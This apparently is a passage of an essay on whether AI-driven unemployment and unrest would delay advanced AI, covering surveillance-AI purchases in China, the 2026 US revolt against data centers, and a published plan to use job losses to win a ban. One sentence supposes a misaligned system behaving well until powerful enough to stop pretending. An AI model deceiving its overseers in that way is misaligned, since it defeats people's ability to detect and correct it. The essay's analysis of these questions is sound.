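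Timing also helped China. If the Cultural Revolution had begun a year earlier, it might have interrupted the months in Shanghai when the physicists still did not know how to make the bomb work. AI developers would be similarly well placed if unrest began after they had solved the main problems and only engineering remained. Disorder that scattered their best researchers could delay them longer if they still needed new ideas.

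### Programmes that people forget

Three cases are too few to show how often research survives an upheaval, especially since successful programmes, such as China's bomb programme, are easier to remember. A book on nuclear weapons during political crises, described on the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* page, covers China, France, the Soviet Union and Pakistan, all of which had built nuclear weapons. A state whose programme collapsed before it produced a bomb would not appear in such a list.

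Failed research also leaves fewer records. When a Russian physicist gave up a project to become a trader, there was often no announcement or missed test date to mark it. And nobody can count the inventions that independent Americans would have patented in the 1930s if they had been able to borrow.

Some programmes did stop for many years. A German company that was building a nuclear power station at Bushehr left after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Iraq bombed the unfinished site during the 1980s, and Russian engineers eventually completed a reactor there, which began supplying electricity in 2011. The revolution was only one cause of the delay, and Iran was buying a known technology rather than inventing one. But the project had needed foreign equipment and expertise, and Iran took more than 15 years to find another country willing to finish it.

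## How unrest could increase demand for AI and weaken its oversight

Unrest could bring resources to AI developers, whereas the argument that it would stop advanced AI assumes that it takes resources away from them. A government facing riots may buy AI tools to watch crowds and identify suspects. These sales give AI companies money and sometimes access to police data, which help them build better products. If the tools then make riots rarer, disorder is also less likely to interrupt AI development.

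If unrest made developers work faster than normal, r in the formula for delay would be above 1, and advanced AI would arrive sooner.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence for this comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested each step in *AI-tocracy*, using data on facial recognition. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of events from news reports. Among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

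The economists compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. After a quarter with more unrest than usual, security agencies bought more AI. About 18 extra events in one quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it.

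Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives police little other reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, accounting for whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the earlier estimate.

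It is harder to tell whether the tools worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI, and a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where police already owned more AI. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in past AI purchases (a large but not extreme difference) reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals.

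This is the least certain step. In two of the four versions of the test, the effect of AI without cameras narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Police also chose where to buy AI, so places with a lot of it may have differed in ways the economists could not measure.

The companies benefited too. The economists looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a place with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which is a large change because very few exported. Other facial-recognition companies did not seem to be harmed.

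Any government contract in a place with unrest might help a company, perhaps through political connections. When the economists compared security contracts with other government contracts in such places, the security contracts still led to more software. But in one version that accounted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference shrank to about four products and was no longer statistically significant. The difference remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest.

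### Whether the effect extends to advanced AI

These results show that unrest can help part of the AI industry, but facial recognition is very different from the general models that might lead to advanced AI. Police can offer a facial-recognition company huge numbers of images that it could not easily get elsewhere. General models learn largely from text and computer code, and their developers need compute more than street footage.

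The new products were also mostly modest improvements. Beraja and colleagues could not check whether the growth of facial recognition reduced other AI research. If police contracts drew engineers away from work on general models, unrest could slow advanced AI even as the AI industry grew.

The sums are also small. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the few Chinese export deals for surveillance AI with a known price, the median was worth $22.5 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 750 times that.

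Governments might spend far more on general models to read intercepted messages, summarise witness statements and search years of police files. If a frightened government spent $10 billion a year on them, that would equal about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the money let one developer use 15% more compute for research, its research would go about 7% faster under the square-root rule. Two years of unrest would then bring advanced AI forward by less than two months, and a loss of investors' confidence could easily delay it by more than that.

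A government may not need the best models to control its population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state and police AI systems and concluded that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable. China's policing platform in Xinjiang, for example, collects data with advanced image recognition but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. A state that can control people with cheap, older software has less reason to pay for frontier research.

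The effect of unrest on demand may also be limited to certain kinds of government. The 2025 paper examined 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies did not import more of it during unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI in the years just before unrest, and unrest did not increase their imports of American surveillance AI.

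Most leading developers are in the United States, so this limit is important. American police could buy from American companies, and the trade data would not include those purchases. Sania and colleagues found that three of the six systems they studied were adopted after a security crisis, including Flock Safety's licence plate cameras, now used in more than 6,000 American cities. But they chose each case because it involved surveillance or a similar use of AI, and did not look for crises after which governments bought nothing, so their study cannot establish how often unrest leads to new purchases.

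The evidence that unrest would increase demand for AI is much stronger for China. A Chinese developer that sold both police software and general models could use profits from the software to fund the models. A US government that considered AI vital to security might help developers more by protecting their sites and approving their power supply than by buying surveillance tools.

### The limits of AI policing

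Even if governments bought much more AI, it might not keep order. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting dissent must either flag many innocent people or miss many real opponents. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. It would probably flag all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people. The system would be useless unless police acted on its warnings, but investigating everyone it flagged would waste their time and make enemies.

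Better software would reduce these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to adapt by changing their slang, leaving their phones at home or wearing masks. Officials may also distort the data. In 2022 local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Later that year, protests against Covid restrictions spread across China despite its surveillance, and the government soon lifted most of the restrictions.

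In a more extreme case, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

These cases are consistent with the Chinese statistics, which cover mostly small, local events before 2021. A tool that prevents some of those events may still fail when millions of people protest at once. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect. That would help against a small group of saboteurs, who are a more likely threat to data centers than a national uprising.

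If mass unemployment led one person in 100 to plan violence, about half of the people flagged by the same 99% accurate system would be real threats. But the police would have to deal with nearly 10,000 real threats for every million people scanned. AI could identify these people, but the government would still need enough loyal officers to arrest them.

### More police and personal AI

Governments could hire more officers, as one reader of the 2023 essay about a revolt expected. This might be affordable even before AI made a country much richer. Suppose the United States hired a million of its 26 million unemployed people as officers, at $100,000 each per year. This would reduce unemployment and cost $100 billion a year, about a sixth of the cost of paying every unemployed person $2,000 a month. But training the officers would take time, and some might sympathise with the rioters.

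In China, AI seems to have replaced some police. Beraja and colleagues found that departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits did desk work. A government that replaced police with AI would save money but have fewer officers to send to a riot.

Another reader thought a revolt would never start. By the time AI had taken so many jobs, each potential rebel would have a personal AI like ChatGPT but much more powerful. It could distract them with personalised entertainment and news, and alert the authorities if they became radical or tried to organise.

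The essay's author replied that people who had lost their careers to AI would probably boycott it, and that those already set on violence would not listen to a machine telling them to trust the government, particularly in the United States. The author thought only total control of information could prevent a revolt, and considered such control unacceptable. The author also argued that the public might tolerate a crackdown on one group at a time if unemployment spread slowly, but that if nearly everyone lost their work at once, brutality against one group could set off a wider revolt.

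Boycotts are a weak defence against surveillance, because people can delete a chatbot but can't easily avoid cameras owned by neighbours, shops and the police. In Moscow, the metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the system had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested former protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

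The author's doubts that technology and entertainment would distract people are more reasonable. Personal AI might calm some people, but there is little evidence that it could do so after they lost their income. The author conceded that distracting people would be easier if job losses came gradually and governments offered more than basic welfare.

### Oversight may suffer before development does

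Unrest could weaken AI regulation more than it slows AI development. If a legislature spends months on emergency relief and policing, it has less time to pass AI safety laws, while developers can keep training models. Unrest could also leave regulators without the staff and budget to enforce those laws. International agreements could fail too, because a government at risk of collapse would find it difficult to negotiate and keep its promises.

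Governments may also exempt AI from oversight when they use it to restore order. The table shows how oversight worked in the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied.

| System | Place | Official purpose | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Fighting crime | Police often record vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, and no specific law regulates the technology |
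| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | The city dropped the system after audits found bias |
| Lavender | Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Finding security threats | Little public information |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments | A 2022 law exempts security agencies from its limits on biometric data |

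SlimmeCheck is the only one of these systems that officials are confirmed to have shut down. It is also the most relevant to mass unemployment, which would give governments many more benefit claims to check. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Amsterdam had time to run those tests and abandon the system, but a city with several times as many claims and a crowd outside the welfare office might have used it anyway.

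None of these systems is advanced AI, and weak rules for police cameras don't necessarily lead to weak rules for AI developers. But if the police came to depend on a developer's general-purpose models, a government might hesitate to suspend a model that failed a safety test, because that would also shut down the software it was using against rioters.

Unrest and surveillance can also accompany a wider loss of accountability. In the 2025 trade paper, Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. They do not claim that AI caused the decline, and think governments seeking more control may explain both the imports and the decline. Among these countries, one of the 21 with above-average imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five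 of the 23 with lower imports, though these numbers are small. A government that faces no fair elections, courts or free press can more easily ignore public concern about AI safety.

### Institutions that fail first

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, goes further and expects institutions to fail before anyone builds superintelligence. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), he argues that the main danger from AI is social upheaval, and possibly the collapse of states, when "5000 years of economic history get compressed into a couple months". He argues that AI merely better than every human expert could be copied into billions of artificial workers, which would overwhelm the institutions needed to manage later risks. He thinks that if people mishandle superintelligence, it will probably be because they had already mishandled the weaker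 AI before it.

Hammond bases the economic part on the Solow model, a standard theory of growth in which doubling both labour and capital, such as buildings, machines and chips, doubles output. Doubling labour alone raises output by about 59% if labour has a weight of two-thirds, as economists often assume. Hammond recognises that capital would be the limit, but factories and power stations take years to build, so a change within a couple of months is hard to believe. Institutions might still fail over several years.

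Whether his order of events is right depends on how developers reach superintelligence. If they first sell AI workers to the whole economy, governments could already be in crisis when superintelligence arrives. But research automation currently looks closer than mass unemployment, so governments might face superintelligence with their institutions intact, though perhaps unprepared.

A forum post makes a more modest version of the argument. Its author thinks unemployment above 10%, especially among the young, could destabilise politics, but is not worried about automation in general. In the worst case, jobless young people would start a civil war, which would greatly reduce a government's ability to control the technology that took their jobs. This matters most to people who are relying on governments to prevent an AI catastrophe.

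The post starts from an estimate, attributed to the International Monetary Fund, that AI about as capable as GPT-4 could automate 30% of work in the United States. It says the fund expected AI to make workers more productive in about half of these cases and probably eliminate the jobs in the other half. The author had first expected all of these jobs to disappear and still had doubts about the more hopeful half, but deferred to the fund. Most of the losses had not happened yet, because companies needed expensive engineers to automate each job separately. If that obstacle disappeared, unemployment could rise suddenly by about 15 percentage points. The author did not expect 15% unemployment to bring down the government, and considered the Depression peak of 25% to be roughly the lowest dangerous level.

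Even that limit may be too low, since the American and Australian governments kept control when unemployment was that high in the 1930s. But oversight could weaken long before a civil war. Regulators could lose staff to emergency work, and politicians could postpone safety laws, even if riots were only occasional.

The argument about institutions therefore supports a delay only in extreme cases. If a state collapsed completely, its AI developers would probably lose electricity, deliveries and police protection. In a partial failure, which is more likely and could be more dangerous for everyone, they might keep all three while regulators stopped functioning.

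### Whether one crisis drives out concern for another

Unrest would be more likely to displace safety rules if people could worry about only so many things at once. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry", and researchers have tested it mainly on worry about climate change.

Economic trouble seems to reduce concern about the climate. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming fell from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011, while unemployment rose from about 5% to 9%. Other things changed in those years, including the politics of climate policy. But Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, also found a link at the state level. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and became less likely to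 support policies to limit warming.

Covid, by contrast, does not seem to have reduced concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that they had become less concerned. The respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that Covid made people pay less attention to climate change, but not worry about it less.

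If newspapers stop covering a problem and politicians work on something else, that may be enough to delay a law, even if voters remain worried. The results from the recession are also more relevant to mass unemployment than those from Covid, when governments replaced much of the income people lost.

AI differs from climate change in that people would blame it for the unemployment. Concern about AI would probably rise, and voters might demand limits on it. But they might care more about jobs than about misaligned systems. A government could tax companies that replace workers with AI, or forbid them from dismissing clerks, without requiring any safety tests. If the restrictions applied only to the use of AI, developers could continue their research.

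Unrest that delayed advanced AI could still leave people less safe if it delayed oversight more. Suppose that without unrest, a law requiring independent safety tests would take effect in 2030 and a developer would build advanced AI in 2031. If unrest delayed the law by three years and the AI by one, the AI would arrive in 2032, a year before the tests became compulsory.

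## Whether anger over lost jobs could win a ban

While elections, courts and police still function, people who lose their jobs to AI could try to stop it without rioting. They could vote for limits, campaign for an international ban, or treat AI research as shameful. But angry people would have to agree on a demand that would actually stop advanced AI, and governments would then have to enforce it for years, including in countries where few people were angry.

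Riots might help to win a ban, but enforcing it would require public order, which a revolt would destroy. Inspectors can check a data center only if they can reach it safely, and a fine deters a company only if a court can collect it.

### Stigma as a brake on research

The 2023 essay on moral backlash argues that stigma could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. It says that laws alone would do little because determined developers would evade them, but that if most people considered AGI research evil, friends and neighbours would report anyone doing it.

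Stigma would also push researchers into respectable work in games or cybersecurity, and investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons. Banks, law firms and chip suppliers would drop AI companies to protect their own reputations. Strict laws would then be easier to pass, as they were for chemical weapons after the First World War and for human cloning after the 1990s.

The essay discusses unemployment as a trigger before it turns to sexual and violent uses of AI. Lawyers, accountants and teachers who lost their jobs would have time to organise, savings to live on, and worries about their children's prospects. In May 2023 the author expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years.

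The bans on chemical weapons and cloning are weak precedents for a ban on AI, since neither technology promised profits on the scale that investors expect from AI. The essay also mentions fields that survived stigma, such as behaviour genetics, where the people who stayed were unusually willing to be disliked. Stigma could make AI more dangerous if the researchers who cared most about public harm left first. It would also matter less as AI took over more of the research.

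A reader of the essay worried that a movement might not have time to form before AI replaced nearly everyone. Many people still see losing a job to AI as a personal failure, and the reader thought this would change only when enough of them realised that the replacement was about to happen.

Three and a half years later, the backlash is strong, but it has not stopped investment. J.P. Morgan estimates that the largest technology companies will invest $697 billion in data centers in 2026, according to Construction Dive. Opponents have had more success with laws, although these mostly restrict where companies can build rather than what they can research.

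### The revolt against data centers

Most of the organised opposition is to data centers. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from the research group Data Center Watch, found that over two years local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. It counted 142 opposition groups. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of groups rose from 396 to 833 in the three months to the end of March 2026.

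Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports about as much data center disruption in three months as in the whole of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports about half as much disruption by value in the second quarter, when the number of opposition groups grew only to 843. Outright cancellations doubled in the third quarter, according to a Relae count cited in Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the value of the halted investments.

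| Quarter of 2026 | Projects | Value | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July to September | 16 | About $64 billion | Stopped | Johnson; McLaren |

The third-quarter figures leave out projects that opponents only delayed, so they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. In Data Center Watch's first report, delayed projects made up nearly three-quarters of the total value.

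Some governments now pause data center development before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one lasting through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. Officials in Independence County worried about the water supply, though no project had been proposed there. On 14 July New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or pauses by then, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to S&P Global.

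On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Nationally, 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

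Texas could matter most to developers. Its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data center permits, but he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want statewide pauses. Political groups backed by the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections, with little success.

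Data centers may have influenced these results less than it appears. Ruddock points out that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also worried about prices and corruption. Before the election, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decided who won.

All of these limits are local or statewide, and the federal government opposes them. President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

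### Bills and water more than jobs

Most of this opposition is about living near a data center. Data Center Watch's first report listed higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common complaints. The complaints in November 2026 were similar. Trapnell mentions water, electricity, land and noise, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Locally, jobs are usually an argument for a data center, since building one creates work.

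Fear of unemployment plays some part in the opposition to data centers, but it is hard to tell how large a part. 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that many people fear the AI systems that data centers support will threaten their jobs and livelihoods. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about their careers from those worried about their electricity bills.

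People's reasons for opposing data centers affect what would satisfy them. A company can pay for a new substation, install cooling that uses less water, or build farther from houses. Hinojosa's moratorium would last only until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of these measures would help a laid-off accountant, so anger over jobs might be harder to placate and could last longer.

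The revolt is therefore weak evidence about what mass unemployment would do. It shows that Americans can organise against AI quickly and across party lines while unemployment is low, but people who lost their jobs might not direct their anger at data centers or demand an end to AI research. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, expects that in a few years the revolt will look like the "early tremor" of a much larger political upheaval over AI. That is a politician's forecast, but job losses could well add to the movement, which already has hundreds of local groups.

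### How much the backlash could slow AI

So far, companies have kept building data centers at a record rate. Guckes and Bell report in *Data Center Report* that spending on data center construction reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Capacity under construction in North America's main markets rose 25% over a year to a record 7,481 megawatts, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Customers had already leased 80% of that capacity. Construction Dive found that the number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August.

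These figures suggest that companies have replaced many of the projects they lost, but they don't establish that each project moved elsewhere. A developer that leaves one town may find the next one closed to data centers. When Google proposed a data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium. Construction figures are also slow to reflect opposition. Buildings that went up in early 2026 generally had their permits before the backlash grew, and a project blocked in 2026 might not have opened until 2028.

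The November elections could make it harder to build data centers elsewhere. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict them hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction in Texas, is meant mostly to serve Anthropic. At 6,400 megawatts, it is nearly as large as all the capacity CBRE counted under construction in the main markets. A moratorium that stopped construction there would hurt a leading developer far more than dozens of rejected proposals in Ohio would.

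The 45% figure allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose developers planned to double their compute every year, restrictions blocked 45% of the new capacity, and nobody built it elsewhere. Compute would then grow by 55% a year instead of 100%. Its exponential growth rate would be about 63% of normal, and in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, so would the pace of AI progress. Two years of restrictions would delay advanced AI by about nine months. If developers moved two-thirds of the blocked capacity to other states or countries, the delay would be less than three months.

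The assumed two-year delay may be too long. New York's pause lasts at most until July 2027, and the Texas legislature could end Hinojosa's moratorium in the session that finishes in mid-2027. Developers could also put newer chips into existing buildings, or serve fewer customers and use the spare compute for research. The delay would be longer if more states joined in, or if investors decided that American data centers had become too risky.

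### The plan to use job losses

A backlash over jobs would need to achieve much more than this to prevent advanced AI. Sterri and Skjelbred offer the most explicit plan for preventing it, which is to use unrest over automation to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research.

They adapt an idea from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that ordinary safety work could backfire, because preventing small accidents may also prevent the warnings that would persuade the public to support a ban. The philosophers therefore suggest letting accidents happen and using one to campaign for a ban.

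Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would be more likely than accidents to win a ban. Accidents are unpredictable, and a company can describe a small one as a fault it has already fixed. A very large one might come too late to bring the technology under control. There might also be no warning, because a misaligned system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Companies would find it harder to explain away millions of lost jobs. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right about the order of events, those losses would also start before AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

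Job losses would also lead people who take no interest in AI safety to support a ban. Trade unions are the obvious allies, but owners of small businesses and even employers' organisations might join if AI threatened them financially. Unions have more members than AI safety groups and more experience of working across borders. If unemployment rose around the world, or workers in countries slower to adopt AI expected to lose their jobs too, unions could press many governments at once to sign the same ban.

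The plan depends on AI replacing workers quickly. If it replaced them gradually, many would find other jobs, and governments could calm the rest with a series of small concessions. People who lost their jobs at different times might blame themselves for not learning new skills. A sudden shock would make it obvious that workers shared the same problem. It could also discourage them from retraining, since AI might take the new job before they were ready to start it.

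For this reason, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They suggest that supporters of a ban might also have to oppose measures that make automation less painful, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use, and income support like a universal basic income.

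Research on earlier unemployment only partly supports the idea that withholding aid from people who lose their jobs would help win a ban. The Swing riots were worst where labourers had few other ways to earn a living, and European governments faced more unrest when they cut spending. But in Marienthal, the poorest families were the least active in politics. Withholding aid might produce a few months of anger followed by resignation, and a lasting ban needs sustained pressure.

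The data center revolt also counts against the plan. Voters have already removed officials and passed bans without mass unemployment, although Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers face a clear threat. Those voters wanted much less than a worldwide end to frontier research, so the argument may still hold for a ban that broad. But campaigners could try to build on the existing opposition before deciding that workers have to suffer first.

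### Harm, misuse and secrecy

The most obvious objection to the plan is moral, because it would allow, or even cause, serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than exploiting accidents, which they see as closer to terrorism. Society generally lets companies replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, largely because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

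That defence fits ordinary automation better than it fits the campaigners' plan. A company that automates a factory doesn't need its former workers to suffer, but the plan works only if people who lose their jobs do. The campaigners would also be trying to stop AI before it delivered many of the long-run benefits that are supposed to justify the harm. A worker who lost both a job and income support could reasonably object to being used in this way.

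The plan could also increase other dangers. The risk that someone uses AI to commit an atrocity depends on how widely available the technology is and how many skilled people are willing to misuse it. Sudden unemployment among the highly educated could increase that number. It could also help bring authoritarian governments to power, as it did in Germany in the 1930s, and they might refuse to cooperate on a ban. Instability within countries and tension between them could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

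Sterri and Skjelbred accept that these risks are serious, but reply that slowing automation down would probably fail and could be more dangerous. A ban on using AI at work would have weak support before many people had lost their jobs. Even if a ban passed, investors could keep funding research while they waited for it to end. Companies would then release much more powerful systems all at once, with little experience of how they behaved in practice, and far more people would lose their jobs in a short time.

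This is a reasonable argument against banning the use of AI while research continues, but a poor one against income support, which doesn't keep AI out of workplaces or lead to its sudden release later. A government could pay the unemployed generously and restrict frontier research too. Sterri and Skjelbred would answer that contented people won't demand the restriction, but East Germans received enormous support after 1990 and many still distrusted politics decades later. Income support may therefore reduce the danger of violence and dictatorship while leaving enough anger for a political campaign.

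Even if the plan were justified, it would be difficult to carry out. Campaigners would have to allow enough automation to alarm workers, but not enough to cause chaos. Sterri and Skjelbred think there is room to speed up automation somewhat, because businesses have adopted AI slowly. But AI safety campaigners have little control over how fast companies replace their staff. If they can't change the speed much, they would do little extra harm but also wouldn't get the sudden shock they need.

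The plan would also need secrecy. Workers are unlikely to follow leaders who helped to eliminate their jobs, so one group of campaigners would have to speed up automation while another, apparently separate, group built a coalition with the unions. Sterri and Skjelbred call it an open question whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out, which would defeat the plan. Because they published the plan in a journal, opponents of a ban could use the article to discredit honest campaigners who had nothing to do with it.

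### Allies who want different things

Without the deception, campaigners could still join forces with workers whose jobs AI threatens. In 2022 Matthew Barnett said he was slightly against people concerned about AI risk allying with "neo-Luddites". The two groups want some of the same laws for different reasons, and the difference matters most when someone offers a compromise.

Workers may settle for protection in their own industry. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, whose members contested the use of AI and demanded rules to protect themselves. A union that won such rules might see little reason to spend its members' money on a campaign against superintelligence.

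Some workers also gain from AI, particularly those who build data centers. A moratorium supported by an office workers' union could take work away from members of an electricians' union. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a more extreme version of this split, in which people whose livelihoods depend on AI form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against a movement of people it has displaced. The number of loyalists would increase as the industry grew.

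A ban on AI research might disappoint even workers who had lost their jobs to AI. If an insurer had already replaced its clerks with AI, a ban on training more powerful models would leave the existing software running and the clerks unemployed. Getting their jobs back would require a ban on AI that already worked, which companies and their customers would resist much more strongly. A ban on training would do more for people who still had jobs and expected to lose them. This suggests that a coalition for a ban would be strongest while most jobs still existed, earlier than assumed in the plan to wait for widespread unemployment.

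If a labour movement did win a ban, it might also cover research on making AI safe, because people could come to see that work as a step towards the systems that would replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope unions would learn to distinguish safety research from work on more powerful systems. In their best case, development of the most powerful systems would stop for decades while safety research continued, until governments could safely lift the ban. Campaigners who wanted this outcome would need to persuade their allies before the law was written in a hurry.

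### When protest changes the course of AI

A movement could affect AI before the technology did most of what people feared. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI transforms society. In a social singularity, people who expect advanced AI organise for or against it and gain enough influence over institutions to redirect its development. Predicting advanced AI could then help prevent it, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money.

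An international ban on frontier research would clearly count as a social singularity, but protests and delayed permits are not enough. By this definition, the 2026 backlash has not yet become one. Although it has changed where some companies build, developers are still training more capable models.

The paper is more useful for explaining how a movement might grow than for predicting that one will succeed. The political effect of layoffs depends on whom people blame, even if bad management caused them, so anger at AI could spread faster than actual job losses. Displaced professionals may also organise better than earlier victims of automation. But the paper accepts that such upheavals are very hard to foresee, and that a government that suppressed one could strengthen the existing order for decades. It gives no estimate of how many protesters or what rate of unemployment would be enough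 to win a ban.

It also predicts that countries will react differently. The European Union's welfare states may absorb job losses better, which would leave fewer people angry enough to demand a ban. The Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. China also does not allow independent trade unions, which is a serious problem for Sterri and Skjelbred's hope that labour movements would press governments everywhere. Chinese workers might persuade the party to protect their jobs, but they could hardly force it to accept foreign inspectors.

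### Whether governments could still enforce a ban

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did not write the warning about neo-Luddites. He bases his analysis on a proposed international agreement under which countries would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. They would also move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made powerful models cheaper to train. Each country would let others verify its compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

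Dependence on AI could make an agreement to restrict it politically impossible. As businesses, armies and ordinary people came to rely on AI, they would lose more from restrictions, and investors would have spent enormous sums expecting further progress. Peter Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but notes job losses might counteract public support for AI.

However, employers' dependence on AI would grow along with job losses. A company that has dismissed its accountants needs its accounting software more than before. By the time 15% of the workforce was unemployed, many employers might be unable to operate without AI. The proposed agreement reduces this problem by letting people keep using existing models that are not too dangerous. Employers could then accept the ban more easily, but it would not help the people they had already dismissed.

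Waiting would also make the agreement harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, in three years it would take about 3,700 at the slowest of those rates, or 100 if the need fell tenfold each year. Inspectors can find a data center with 100,000 chips from its size and electricity use, but 100 chips could fit in an ordinary office building.

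The agreement would be even less likely to work if a developer had already trained a dangerous model. Training might need tens of thousands of chips, but a small group of chips can run the finished model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. Peter Barnett counts a model that could automate AI research as dangerous because people could use it to develop a more dangerous one.

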